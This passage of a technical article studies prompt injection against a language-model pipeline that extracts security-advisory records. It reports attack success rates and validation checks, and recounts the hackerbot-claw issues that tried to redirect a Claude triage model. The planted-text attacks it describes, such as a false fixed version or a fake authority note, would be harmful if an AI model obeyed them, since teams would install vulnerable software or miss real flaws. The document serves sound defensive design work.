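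The most effective attack on the labelling task was a false claim of authority, in which the planted text posed as a note from the defender's own security staff. The table compares its success with the average over all attacks and tasks:

| Defense | Average attack success | Malicious entries labelled benign after a false claim of authority |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6% | 68% |
| Prompt marks log fields as untrusted data | 17.3% | 15% |
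| Marking plus a keyword filter | 13.2% | 22% |
| Marking plus a fixed set of outputs | 11.8% | 33% |

The fixed set of outputs did best on average, but against false claims of authority it let through about 40 of 120 malicious entries, compared with 18 for marking alone. That gap is larger than the margin of error, which Pandey and Bhujang put at 7 to 9 percentage points. Their untested explanation is that a false claim of authority more easily tips the model's answer to "benign" when it has few options to choose from.

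The averages also make the defenses look stronger than they are, because two of the four attacks hardly worked even without defenses. Blunt commands to ignore earlier instructions and commands disguised as encoded data never changed a label.

Summaries were the weakest point. Planted text that imitated the end of a log entry and a finished verdict succeeded 96% of the time without defenses, and 38% of the time with fixed outputs. When the planted text succeeded without defenses, the summaries left out the attack, played it down or suggested that nothing needed doing, but none explicitly labeled it "benign". An engineer who reads the summary of an acme-yaml advisory in a ticket should therefore be able to open the original text too.

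GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, the logs were synthetic, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on current models. The nearest recent figures come from Santos-Grueiro's tests of four commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models had to choose between an authorized action and one in which untrusted text set a protected field. They chose the unauthorized action in 85 of 400 hostile cases (21%), and in none of 400 cases when the prompt explained which sources could set which fields.

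That is a large improvement from an easy change. But zero in 400 is consistent with a true rate of about 0.7%, and the cases were fixed in advance, so nobody adapted the attacks to the new prompt. Four open-weight models improved less with a similar prompt, from 196 unauthorized choices in 300 cases to 67. In the phishing tests by Koide and colleagues, results varied even more between models with the same defense, so a team can't assume that a rate measured on one model applies to another.

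None of this contradicts Jacob and colleagues' claim that restricting types prevents prompt injection, because their definition excludes text that only misleads the model with incorrect information. A false "benign" or a false 2.3.1 is a permitted answer to the operator's question, so the acting component still performs its assigned task, but with bad data.

They overstate one claim, that if an attacker manipulates the quarantined model, "no harm will be done to the agent overall". A patching agent that works as designed can still install a vulnerable version.

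### How accurate are records when nobody is attacking?

Accuracy depends a lot on whether the model can copy a value from the text or has to judge it.

Language models can copy details from a report accurately. In *MulitaMiner*, Machado, Lautert and colleagues (2026) extracted 208 findings from three reports by the scanner OpenVAS. They ran three versions of their software with five models on each report, ten times each, for 450 runs. Among records that matched a real finding, 37.5% had the correct score, port, protocol, severity and source with the first version, compared with 90.4% with the third version and the same models. The share of findings missing from the output fell from 20.5% to 1.7%.

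Most of the improvement came from splitting long reports only between findings, setting token limits for each model, and writing a clearer prompt with two worked examples. This is encouraging for teams that can't choose their model, but the test covered only three reports from one scanner.

The share of invented records hardly changed, from 7.1% with the first version to 6.8% with the third. Some of the invented records may be duplicates, because the scoring matches each real finding only once. At 6.8%, the largest report, which had 116 findings, would produce about eight extra records, all in the right form.

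Judging severity is harder. A CVSS score depends on eight components, such as whether the attacker needs an account and whether a user has to click on something. In *From Description to Score*, Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2026) asked six models to infer these components from the descriptions of more than 31,000 CVEs. They removed the CVE identifiers because models used them to recall known scores.

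GPT-5 did best, getting 79.0% of components right on average, compared with 57.4% for always guessing the most common value. Its accuracy ranged from 89.0% for user interaction to 68.0% for the effect on availability. Descriptions often omit the information needed to score a component, so some of these errors would be hard for anyone to avoid. Jafarikhah and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which 68% of human participants changed their ratings when they scored the same flaws again.

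Dixit, Dong and Li (2026), in *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models*, trained a small model on CVEs from 2022 and 2023 and tested it on 36,325 from 2024. It gave the right severity level for 69.9% of them, the right weakness type for 70.9%, and the right values for all eight CVSS components for 48.8%. The model tended to overrate severity, and fewer than half of the flaws it rated critical had that rating in the NVD. Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting the Priorities*, found that four older models also overestimated the urgency of flaws more often than they underestimated it.

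The acme-yaml schema avoids much of this difficulty because its `severity` field calls only for the rating given in the advisory. The `weakness` field requires more judgment whenever the advisory describes the error without giving a CWE number, so it deserves less trust.

The version fields matter most for patching, but no 2026 study seems to have measured how accurately models extract affected versions from advisories. The closest research, *Exploring Early Vulnerability Analysis via Automatic Identification of Vulnerability-Introducing Commits* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), uses source code instead. Its tool, D-SZZ, starts from the code change that fixed a flaw, identifies the data that the fix corrects or checks, and searches the project's history for the change that introduced the flaw. The versions between the two changes are vulnerable.

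D-SZZ achieved F1 scores of 94.4% and 94.7% on two open-source projects. F1 combines the share of flagged versions that are vulnerable with the share of vulnerable versions that the tool flags. *VERCATION* (2026) reports 93.1% for a similar method on 122 flaws and 1,211 versions. These figures don't indicate how well a model would read the same versions from prose.

Models can also misread a correctly stated version range. *PentestEval* (2025) gives an example in which models placed version 5.0.20 outside the range 5.0.0 ≤ version ≤ 5.0.23, but answered correctly when the same range was written in words. Such errors were most frequent in older, weaker models, but there is no reason to use a model for a comparison that a few lines of code can do perfectly.

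### Letting code work out what it can

A similar rule applies to any value that can be calculated from others. Before training, Dixit and colleagues' small model gave both the CVSS components and a final score for 2,000 CVEs, and the score matched the components in only 3.4% of cases. A cross-field check would have rejected nearly all of these records, but it is simpler to leave the score out of the schema and calculate it in code.

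This made the records consistent, but only partly more accurate. The share of records with the right severity level rose from 20.8% to 43.5%, but the average score error grew from 1.58 to 2.08 points because the formula used wrong components.

### Looking values up

A registry lookup catches packages, versions and identifiers that don't exist. In *Assessing and Prioritizing Ransomware Risk Based on Historical Victim Data*, Massengale and Huff (2025) used one in a pipeline that extracts facts from threat reports. Their code looks up every vulnerability identifier in the NVD and every attack technique in MITRE's ATT&CK catalog, and people then review the results.

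Asking a model whether a CVE identifier is real is no substitute for looking it up. In *Using LLMs for Security Advisory Investigations*, Abdullah, Nugroho and colleagues (2025) gave ChatGPT 100 made-up CVE identifiers. It flagged none of them as fake and wrote believable advisories for 97.

The lookup shows only that something exists. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) examined the library versions that ten models chose when writing Python code. Most were real releases on PyPI, Python's package registry, but many had known vulnerabilities. The false 2.3.1 is the same kind of error, because the version exists but is the wrong one.

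### Asking a second source

If the model shortens the affected range and leaves out version 2.3.1, the validator needs a database of vulnerable versions to catch the error. It can query OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source software. *A Ground-Truth-Based Evaluation of Vulnerability Detection Across Multiple Ecosystems* (2026) explains that a program sends OSV a package and a version, and OSV compares the version with its recorded ranges and returns the identifiers of all the flaws that affect that version.

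An empty answer for 2.3.1 can mean either that the version is safe or that OSV has no entry for the flaw yet. The controller should therefore also query a version that the record lists as affected, such as 2.3.0, and look for the advisory's identifier in both answers. It should take that identifier from the feed that delivered the advisory, not from the model.

| OSV lists the flaw for 2.3.0 | OSV lists the flaw for 2.3.1 | What the controller should do |
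|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Accept the fixed version |
| Yes | Yes | Reject the record |
| No | No | Treat the check as unable to run, and fail closed |
| No | Yes | Reject the record |

For the false acme-yaml record, an accurate OSV entry would produce the second row.

*The Distributed Open-Source Vulnerability Ecosystem* (2026) notes that OSV and GitHub's advisory database both record version ranges by package, which makes them better suited than plain CVE entries to checking an extracted range. But the second source has to be independent of the first, and databases copy from one another. *Investigating Vulnerability Disclosures in Open-Source Software* (2025) found that 99.3% of GitHub's security advisories refer to the NVD. If a false range has spread from one advisory to three databases, their agreement is no further evidence that the range is correct.

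Trusted databases also contain accidental errors. Qi and colleagues reported 16 wrong version records to the NVD, which confirmed and corrected all of them. VERCATION found 202 incorrect versions in NVD reports, and *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?* (2026) reports 434 wrong weakness labels, confirmed by hand. A mismatch between the extracted record and the database is therefore a good reason to have a person check, but it doesn't prove that the extracted record is wrong.

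A mismatch in severity is even weaker evidence of an error. Zhang, Massacci and Zhang (2026), in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities*, found widespread disagreement between the NVD and CNAs over CVSS components. The same CNA sometimes gave different ratings to two CVEs with identical descriptions and weakness types.

A tool like D-SZZ would be a more independent source because it examines the code rather than the advisory's wording. But it needs to start from the right fix, and if the controller takes the link to the fix from the advisory, an attacker may be able to change that link too.

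### Finding the evidence in the text

The controller can also require the model to cite the text that supports each value. To keep free text out of the record, it can number the advisory's lines beforehand and have the model return only a line number. Ordinary code then checks whether that line contains the value. Pandey and Bhujang suggest something similar for logs, where the model would have to cite specific fields to support a verdict of "benign", but they didn't test it.

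This check catches values that the model made up. If the record gives 2.4.0 as the fix and the cited line doesn't contain "2.4.0", the validator rejects the record. The check doesn't catch the planted 2.3.1, because the planted sentence contains that number.

It would also reject some correct answers. An advisory that describes "all 2.x releases before 2.3.5" as affected never mentions 2.3.4. A boolean field for whether the range includes its upper limit would solve this, since the model could then copy 2.3.5 as the limit and mark it as excluded.

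Line numbers also help the controller check whether a value comes from an authoritative source. If a page has a maintainer's notice followed by public comments, the controller can reject any fixed version whose supporting line is in the comments.

### Asking another model

Models often make the same errors, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent. In Jafarikhah and colleagues' study, all six models gave the wrong answer on availability for 28.7% of the CVEs. With independent errors at the same individual rates, that would have happened for only about 0.4%. Combining the six models with a further trained classifier raised average accuracy from 78.55% for GPT-5 alone to 79.54%.

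Very different systems also share errors. Dixit and colleagues compared their trained model with a much simpler classifier based on word frequencies. Both were wrong about severity for 24.2% of the CVEs, compared with about 10% if their errors had been independent, probably because both lacked the same facts. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* similarly found that models from different companies chose the same vulnerable library versions.

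An attacker makes the problem worse because every model reads the same planted text. In tests by Trad and colleagues, most of the bug reports that had fooled three models also fooled a stronger one. It is still useful to send a record to a person when two models disagree, but a record shouldn't be allowed to trigger more actions because they agree.

### What each check catches

The table applies the checks to six false acme-yaml records. It leaves out agreement between models, which depends on the models and the text.

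| False record | Version order | Package registry | OSV | Cited line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix is 2.3.1, affected range ends at 2.3.4 | Yes | No | Yes, if it lists the flaw | No |
| Fix is 2.3.1, affected range ends at 2.3.0 | No | No | Yes, if it lists the flaw | No |
| Fix is 2.3.6, which doesn't exist | No | Yes | No | No |
| Fix is 2.4.0, a real release that the advisory never mentions | No | No | Only if 2.4.0 is vulnerable | Yes |
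| Planted text changes the severity to "low" | No | No | Weak evidence at best | No |
| The whole flaw is invented | No | No | Not if OSV has copied the advisory | No |

The four checks together cover the version fields fairly well, so the controller should require all of them before an automatic upgrade. Severity has no comparable checks. A team can use it to help prioritize advisories for review, but a "low" from the model shouldn't remove an advisory from the queue.

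An invented flaw is the hardest error to detect. Exposing one requires testing the code, as Berger did for the fake SQLite advisories, and an extraction pipeline doesn't do that. The damage depends mostly on the fix the record gives. An unnecessary upgrade to a sound release takes some testing time, but a false "no_fix" could lead a team to switch off a library that works well. The controller should therefore always let a person decide how to respond to "no_fix".

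## What happens when every retry fails?

An item reaches exhaustion when it uses up its retry budget without producing a valid record. The pipeline should then fail closed, which means withholding permission to act whenever a check fails, errors or cannot run. For acme-yaml, the pipeline upgrades nothing based on the advisory until a person has read it.

### Failing closed and failing open

In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder listed "fail-safe defaults" among their principles for protecting information in computers. A system should refuse access by default and grant it only when stated conditions hold. They argued that this makes mistakes easier to detect. If a programmer gets a condition wrong, the system usually refuses somebody who should have had access, and people soon notice. If a system grants access by default and lists the exceptions, a mistake can let in the wrong person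 without anybody noticing.

MITRE's *CWE-636*, the current catalog entry for the opposite fault, failing open, cites their paper. The entry defines failing open as a design that responds to an error by falling back to a less secure state than other available options. According to MITRE, developers typically do this because they want the product to "fail functional", which keeps administration and support costs down. One of the entry's examples is a network switch, which normally sends traffic only to the intended recipient. If its address table overflows, the switch may start sending all traffic to every machine, and an attacker can deliberately cause the overflow.

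An attacker can also exhaust the retries by planting text that makes the model refuse or keep writing until it hits the length limit. The code that handles exhausted retries therefore needs as much testing as the code that handles valid records.

### How ordinary code fails open

This short program fails open in three places:

```python
def get_record(advisory):
    for attempt in range(3):
        reply = ask_model(advisory)
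        try:
            return validate(reply.body)
        except Exception:
            pass
    return json.loads(reply.body)

try:
    record = get_record(advisory)
except Exception:
    record = {}

severity = record.get("severity", "low")
if severity in ("high", "critical"):
    open_ticket(advisory)
```

The last line of `get_record` returns the final attempt even if the validator rejected it. For example, if all three acme-yaml attempts give 2.3.1 as the fix, the validator rejects all three, and the function returns the third. Whoever wrote that line probably thought an imperfect record was better than none.

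If the final reply isn't JSON, the same line raises an error, and the code that catches it substitutes an empty record. The program then fills in "low" for the missing severity and opens no ticket. An attacker can therefore prevent a ticket by making the model answer in prose, without having to get a false value past the validator.

Arifin, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic VM*, measured how a missing value can hide a flaw. Their system, AgenticVM, collects scanner findings, uses a small trained model to fill in missing CVSS components, and puts flaws that score at least 7.0 in a high-priority queue. When they removed the small model, flaws with incomplete scores never reached the queue, which shrank from six items to four. These numbers are small, but the full system averaged 5.8 items over five repeat runs, so chance probably doesn't explain the drop. Arifin and colleagues describe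 leaving such flaws out as conservative, but it hides them.

Public databases list similar faults from 2026 in other software:

- An empty value. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, could give a device wider permissions than intended after a request that listed no permissions at all, according to cve.yack.one's *Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open')*.
- A missing value. OpenClaw's code for the chat program Mattermost could also fail open when a message didn't state its channel type. GCVE's *Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open')* lists this among 129 entries of the same kind.
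- An unknown value. fast-jwt, a library that handles login tokens, accepted tokens with extensions marked "critical" that it didn't understand. The standard requires it to reject them, as GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* explains.

Code that repairs malformed output can fail open more gradually. *Springdrift* (2026), which describes a long-running agent system, warns that JSON repair rules pile up and "silently accept drift in output format", for example when a model starts using different field names. Springdrift has its models write XML instead and checks it against a formal schema. The strict check prevents the drift, so a strict JSON validator works too.

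The `extract` function from the retry loop avoids all three faults in the short program because, when it fails, the calling code gets no values to misuse.

### Closing the action, keeping the item open

Refusing to act on an advisory prevents a bad upgrade, but it also leaves acme-yaml 2.3.4 running with a known flaw, so refusal is less safe here than in most software. The 1975 argument is also weaker here because it depends on people noticing a wrongful refusal, and nobody notices that a ticket was never created. Someone who wants the flaw to stay unpatched gains as much from a dropped advisory as from a false version number.

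The pipeline therefore has to block the action, so that nothing changes on any machine, but keep the item open. The item stays in a queue, with a named person and a deadline, until that person closes it or the team's inventory shows that no machine still runs an affected version.

The controller should create the queue entry when the advisory arrives, before it calls the model. If the pipeline crashes, the entry still exists, and a scheduled job can report every entry that has gone an hour without a decision. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes a similar rule in a system that repairs a cloud provider's network. If one of its agents doesn't respond within a set time, the software passes the incident to a human operator.

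The block should cover only actions based on this advisory. If running out of retries blocked every acme-yaml update, anyone could stop the team from patching by submitting text that no model can process.

The valid answer "not_listed" needs an extra check. It means the advisory concerns software the team doesn't run, so the pipeline can close the item without human review. An attacker could plant text to try to get that answer for acme-yaml. Before accepting it, the validator should search the advisory for the names of installed packages, ignoring case and punctuation, and reject the record if it finds one. Packages with everyday names, such as the Python library requests, will cause some false alarms.

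### An illustrative scale

An item's autonomy level is how much the pipeline may do with it before a person must approve. The scale below is an example, and a team could reasonably use more or fewer levels.

| Level | What the pipeline does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Applies the update | Reads a report afterward |
| 2 | Prepares the update | Approves or rejects it |
| 1 | Recommends an update in a ticket | Decides, and carries it out |
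| 0 | Blocks the action and sends the advisory's identifier and source link | Reads the advisory and fills in the record |

*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of AI in IT operations, defines autonomy by the strongest action a system takes without a new human decision, regardless of model size or fluency. By that definition, acme-yaml moves from level 2 to level 3 only if someone changes what the controller allows; switching to a better model isn't enough.

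At level 0 the person sees none of the model's output. Malik's scale has no equivalent level; it runs from "advisory", where the agent suggests actions and a human carries them out, to "self-improving", where the agent can refine its own procedures. When Malik's system can't resolve an incident, it still gives engineers its suggestions. That is reasonable when most of the input comes from the company's own equipment. When the input is a stranger's text, an attacker may have planted the suggestion, and a busy engineer who sees "fixed in 2.3.1" next to the link may install that version.

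The controller should build the link from the identifier in the advisory feed, after checking that identifier against a strict pattern. The link must not come from the model either, because a link copied out of the advisory could lead anywhere.

### Choosing a level

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), agents at the second-highest level contact their user only when something blocks them, such as a failure or an action that needs approval. That raises the question, which the paper leaves open, of how an agent can reliably know when to ask. In record extraction the model doesn't have to know, because ordinary code decides from the cause of failure, the source and the severity:

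| Result | Source | Highest level | Deadline, low or medium severity | Deadline, any other severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every check passed by the second attempt | Maintainers | 3 | None | None |
| Every check passed, but on the third attempt or with no OSV entry yet | Maintainers | 2 | One week | One day |
| Every check passed | Anyone else | 1 | One week | One day |
| Valid record with a version "not_stated", or "no_fix" | Any | 1 | One week | One day |
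| Exhausted: malformed output, schema violation or outage | Any | 0 | One week | One day |
| Exhausted: refusal, cut-off reply or wrong versions | Any | 0 | One day | One day |

If several rows apply, the lowest level takes precedence. The deadlines apply to whoever must approve, decide or read. Planted text can easily cause the failures in the last row, so that row has the same deadline for every severity, and the reviewer should know to look for tampering.

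While OSV has no entry for the flaw, the pipeline may prepare the update but not apply it.

Severity affects only the deadline, not the level. An item that has used up its retries has no valid record to take a severity from, and anyone who can plant text can try to get the item rated low. A low or medium rating should therefore count only if it comes from a source the submitter can't edit, such as a score assigned by NIST's own analysts. A high or critical rating can come from anywhere, since a false one wastes only some of the reviewer's time. Any flaw in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog gets the one-day deadline too. Because NIST now scores fewer entries itself, many items will have no trustworthy rating and will also get that deadline.

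The exact deadlines are a matter of judgment. In *SoK*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) examined more than 300,000 CVE records and found that disclosures more than doubled in 2026, with a growing share rated high or critical. The time from disclosure to attack had not noticeably changed. Teams therefore seem to have many more flaws to handle in about the same time per flaw as before.

### Down automatically, up by a person

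The pipeline may lower an item's level by itself, but only a person may raise it. Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, propose the same rule for AI agents in general. An agent in their framework has a separate level for each skill, based mainly on its correction rate, the share of outputs that a person had to correct. It moves up only if all of these hold:

- The correction rate is lower than it was three review periods earlier.
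- The rate is also at or below a fixed limit.
- Enough outputs pass an automatic quality score, if the team has a reliable one.
- A person has authorized the change, and the system has a record of it.

The agent moves down automatically if the correction rate climbs too high or the inputs become too unfamiliar.

Taken literally, the first condition would stop an agent that never needed correcting from moving up, because its correction rate can't fall below zero. A team that borrows the rule should require only that the rate hasn't risen. Weber and Taneja also warn that a low correction rate may mean that reviewers have stopped checking carefully, and they recommend occasionally testing reviewers with planted cases. Their pilot measured the quality of an agent's answers but didn't test the rules for moving between levels, so those rules are supported only by argument.

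That argument is stronger for vulnerability text than for most agent work, because outsiders write the text on which the agent's track record is based. Someone who had taken over a small project could publish twenty accurate advisories to raise the agent's success rate, and then publish a false one. Malik's system promotes agents that meet set standards for long enough, such as a high success rate and few human overrides. This makes more sense for equipment faults than for text that an attacker can write.

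In the acme-yaml pipeline, a person sets a ceiling for each package, the highest level any of its items can reach, and code can also lower it. Malik's system has "circuit breakers" that reduce an agent's authority for one type of incident when the failure rate for that type passes a threshold, or for everything when the overall rate jumps. The patching pipeline could do this for one source or for the whole queue.

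A change of level can fail partway, for example if the database that stores ceilings stops responding. The item should then get the lower of the two levels. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) has a similar rule, under which a failed change leaves the agent inactive, quarantined or restricted instead of letting it keep its previous permissions.

A person raises an exhausted item from level 0 by reading the advisory and filling in the record by hand. The validator checks this record too, since people can mistype version numbers. A successful rerun with a newer model isn't enough by itself to raise the item, and neither is a new revision of the advisory. But if a bad schema edit has sent 200 items to level 0, one person can release them all for another run with a single decision.

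### The routing code

The table and the ceiling fit into a few lines of Python-style pseudocode:

```python
def choose_level(item, record, attempt):
    level = 0
    if record is not None:
        level = 1
        if item.from_maintainers is True and has_versions(record) is True:
            level = 2
            if attempt <= 2 and osv_confirms(item, record) is True:
                level = 3
    return min(level, item.ceiling)

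def process(item):
    open_item(item)
    record, code, attempt = extract(item.text)
    level = choose_level(item, record, attempt)
    write_log(item, record, code, attempt, level)
    if level == 0:
        notify_person(item.id, item.source, code)
    else:
        hand_over(level, typed_copy(record))
```

`choose_level` follows the 1975 principle by starting with no permission and adding some only when a condition holds. If it started at 3 and subtracted instead, a programmer who forgot a rule would leave the item at level 3. The comparisons use `is True` because Python treats any non-empty string as true, so a looser test would raise the level if a lookup returned "no" or "unknown".

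`hand_over` passes on the level and a fresh copy of the typed fields, with the summary as an opaque value. A separate branch, not shown in the code, closes items that have a confirmed "not_listed". If `choose_level` or `write_log` raises an error, `process` stops before anything acts, and the scheduled job finds the open item within about an hour. The pipeline never applies an update that it couldn't log.

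Suppose the planted sentence in the acme-yaml advisory works every time:

1. The controller opens an item for the advisory, which has the invented identifier ACME-2026-014.
2. The first attempt gives 2.3.4 as the last affected version and 2.3.1 as the fix. The validator rejects the record, and a version error allows only one more attempt.
3. The second attempt gives the same versions. `extract` returns `None`, the code "versions" and the attempt number 2.
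4. `choose_level` returns 0. The advisory came from the maintainers and somebody had set a ceiling of 3 for acme-yaml, but neither matters without a record.
5. The controller writes the log entry and notifies an engineer, who has one day.
6. The engineer opens the advisory and finds a sentence addressed to automated readers. After checking the project's release notes, the engineer enters 2.3.5 as the fix, and the validator accepts the record.
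7. The engineer approves the upgrade and tells the maintainers about the planted sentence. The item closes once the inventory shows no machine on versions 2.0.0 to 2.3.4.

### What to log

The log should let somebody work out months later why the pipeline acted or didn't. Each attempt gets an entry, and the entry for the last attempt also contains the decision. For acme-yaml, the last one looks like this:

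```json
{
  "item": "ACME-2026-014",
  "source": "maintainer_feed",
  "input_sha256": "5be1...c07a",
  "model": "reader-2026-11-18",
  "schema": "advisory-v7",
  "attempt": 2,
  "stop_reason": "finished",
  "field": "fixed_version",
  "rule": "above_last_affected",
  "level": 0,
  "passed_on": {
    "item": "ACME-2026-014",
    "source": "maintainer_feed",
    "code": "versions"
  }
}
```

The `input_sha256` value is a 64-character hash of the advisory (shortened in the example) that changes if anyone alters a single character of the text. It identifies the revision the model read without copying the text into the log. Matching hashes show that somebody has submitted the same text twice.

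The `model` field should hold the exact version that produced the reply, because providers often let developers request a model by a general name and later change which version that name refers to. The test program in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* records the exact version for every attempt, along with the attempt number, token counts, raw reply and error details. The acme-yaml log keeps the raw reply elsewhere and adds the reason the model stopped.

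`passed_on` holds the exact object the controller sent. At level 0, this is the message to the engineer. At higher levels, it is the typed record that the acting component received, with a handle in place of the summary. A log of only the model's reply wouldn't show that object, because the controller builds a new one after the checks.

### Keeping rejected text out of the log

The log entry contains only numbers, hashes, checked identifiers and words from a list the team wrote. The rejected reply belongs in a separate store, under the item's identifier and attempt number, because an attacker may have written part of it and many people read the logs.

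The Open Source Security Foundation's guide to secure Python gives an example of a forged log entry. A program logs the username whenever a login fails, and an attacker enters a username containing a line break followed by text that imitates a log entry. The log then shows a second failed login, by "administrator", that never happened. In an extraction pipeline, an attacker could use the same trick to forge a record that a person had approved an upgrade. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University warns that if somebody opens the log in a web browser, planted text can run as a script and steal an administrator's login cookie.

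The rejected value also appears in Pydantic's default error message, so the controller should log the field and the rule but not the message. As in the retry messages, the log shouldn't name a field the model invented, and can use "unexpected_field" instead.

Text in the separate store also needs escaping, which replaces special characters with harmless codes. JSON encoding turns a line break into the two characters `\n`, so the text can't start a new entry. A web page that shows the text also needs HTML escaping, so the browser displays any script as text instead of running it.

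Escaping doesn't protect language models, because they can still read escaped text. Security teams increasingly use models to summarize logs, and text planted in a log can change a model's verdict, as it did in the tests with GPT-4o mini. No model with tools should be able to read the store. A person investigating an item can open the text through a page that labels it as untrusted.

### How three published designs handle failure

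The advice to block the action and keep the item open combines ideas from several systems. The simplest published example of blocking is a workflow at Datadog, a monitoring software company. A Claude model sorts new issues in one of Datadog's public repositories and writes a short file with the responsible team, a Slack channel, a confidence level and an explanation. In February 2026, an account called hackerbot-claw, which claimed to be an AI agent, opened two hostile issues there. One told the model to label every open issue, and the other told it to edit a file of code owners. Both also asked for a story in the explanation field, and the first added that the story would then appear in Slack. *When an AI agent came knocking*, a post on the company's blog by Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, reports that the model ignored all of these instructions.

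The attacker had included the whole answer in the required format, with the confidence set to "HIGH". A pipeline that relied on the confidence value in the model's output would have let the attacker choose that value.

Hamsen and colleagues then published a sample workflow that puts a category label on each proposed code change. It handles the untrusted title in four steps:

1. Code writes the title to a file.
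2. The model may read only that file, and may edit only one other file, where it puts the category.
3. Code reads the first line of the answer and compares it with the three permitted categories. Anything else, including an empty or missing file, stops the workflow with an error.
4. Only the last step, which applies the label, receives the token that can change the repository.

After an error, the code change has no label but stays open in the repository, where a maintainer will see it, so the workflow doesn't have to alert anyone. If a team copied this design for advisories, the same error would appear in a build log, but the advisory wouldn't appear in anyone's queue.

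*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) adds a person to the design. The system handles alerts from security monitoring software, and attackers write part of the content of those alerts. The model can propose only actions from a short fixed list, such as blocking an internet address or stopping a program. It supplies the target, and code checks the target's format and builds the command.

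Koutidis and colleagues simulated three attacks, which set off 54 alerts and led to 41 proposed actions. Of these, 36 were right. One had the right action but the wrong target, which they say the format check would have rejected. The other four blocked the attacker's address when the right response was to disable a stolen account. Those four were valid in every respect that code could check, so only a human reviewer could have stopped them. The test held all 41 actions for approval and carried out none, so it doesn't show whether a reviewer would have caught the four.

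The model also responded unevenly to different attacks, which the totals don't show. The password-guessing attack produced 36 actions from 26 alerts, while the attack that opened a remote command line produced one action from 14. The system groups related alerts into incidents, which may explain part of the gap. Still, a reviewer who sees only proposed actions never learns about alerts that led to none. An advisory queue avoids this by listing every item, including those for which the pipeline proposed nothing.

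Koutidis and colleagues also put a filter in front of the model. It caught 189 of 200 planted attacks (94.5%) and wrongly blocked one of 1,000 harmless log lines. The same model without the filter caught 50 of the attacks. This is far better than the filters did against malicious bug reports, but the task was easier because the attacks came from public collections of harmful requests. Such requests look out of place in a log, while "2.3.1 fixes this" looks normal in an advisory. The filter also raised the median time per call from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds. When the filter blocks an alert, the system returns a standard refusal and the model never analyzes the alert. A team using such a filter on advisories would have to send every blocked item to a person, because otherwise an attacker could hide a real flaw by adding an obvious attack to its description.

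The system stores the model's reasons with each command for later audits. These reasons are useful evidence, but the model wrote them after reading an attacker's text, so they belong in the separate store.

AgenticVM is the closest of these designs to the acme-yaml pipeline. It validates its records against a schema, sends output that it can't parse to a fallback review, and can flag uncertain severity predictions for a person. A person must also approve any action that is destructive or affects live systems. Arifin and colleagues report that these controls contained errors without stopping the work. They don't report how many records went to review or what the reviewers decided, so readers can learn little from their results about how well the approval step works.

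Approval also depends on what the approver reads. In AgenticVM's largest test, a language model wrote 78 of the 82 recommendations. These draw on source material but are still free text, and an approver may not notice if a planted sentence has influenced one. At level 2 of the acme-yaml scale, the approval page should therefore show the typed record and the result of each check first, with a link to the original advisory. The model's summary can go below, labelled as untrusted.

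## What does failing closed cost?

A pipeline that fails closed will sometimes stop on a harmless advisory. The upgrade then waits until a person has read the text. Nobody seems to have measured this delay or the time people spend reading for advisory extraction, but two 2026 studies counted how much work strict checks stopped in agents that use tools.

### Useful work lost

Santos-Grueiro tried the typed-release system on 400 runs of a coding agent working in software repositories:

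| Outcome | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Finished the task safely | 231 | 58% |
| Unparseable output | 73 | 18% |
| Readable proposal without authorization | 61 | 15% |
| Ran with authorization but missed the task | 35 | 9% |

No unauthorized action got through. At most, the checks caused the 134 failures in the two middle rows, a third of all runs. Some of those runs would have failed anyway, but Santos-Grueiro doesn't report results for the same tasks without the checks, so we don't know how many.

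In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) tested a design with four roles. A planner proposes a command, a rule-based gate allows or refuses it, an executor runs it, and an auditor reviews the log. The main results come from two parts of a 313-case benchmark. Of 117 disguised dangerous commands, 98.3% went through when the agent acted directly, compared with 7.7% under the full design plus an operating-system sandbox, which limits the files a program can change. The protected system also wrongly refused six of 54 ordinary tasks (11.1%).

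With so few tasks, the true refusal rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 22%. Jing first counted 11 refusals, then found that a simulation of the sandbox had misclassified five reads as writes. Jing traces the other six to the gate allowing changes in folders where the sandbox didn't. A patching pipeline could lose work the same way if the packages listed in its schema differ from those the acting component may upgrade.

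Neither study's figures transfer directly to advisories. A coding agent writes patches of any length, while an acme-yaml record has seven short fields, so unparseable output should be rarer in extraction. Jing's attacks were commands such as deleting a protected file, and the sandbox stopped 27 of the 36 that the other checks had let through. A sandbox wouldn't stop the planted version 2.3.1, because installing it looks like any other upgrade. Also, a refused task in these tests was lost, but an advisory that exhausts its retries goes to a person who can still finish the extraction.

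To measure how many records it loses by failing closed, a team can run 200 past advisories with known answers through the pipeline. It should count items that run out of retries separately from wrong records, since a stricter check can turn wrong records into items that run out of retries. If ten of the 200 run out, the estimated rate is 5%, with an uncertainty range of about 3% to 9%.

### The reviewers' workload

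If 5% of 200 daily advisories exhaust their retries and each of those takes ten minutes to review, review takes 200 × 0.05 × 10 = 100 minutes a day. Items that need approval at the higher autonomy levels add to that time.

Both assumptions are cautious. In Verma's tests on harmless text, fewer than 1% of records were still invalid after four attempts, although those tests did not include version or registry checks. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) cites a rate of 12 security alerts an hour, or five minutes each. An advisory that has used up its retries probably takes longer, because the engineer also has to check the release notes and fill in a record.

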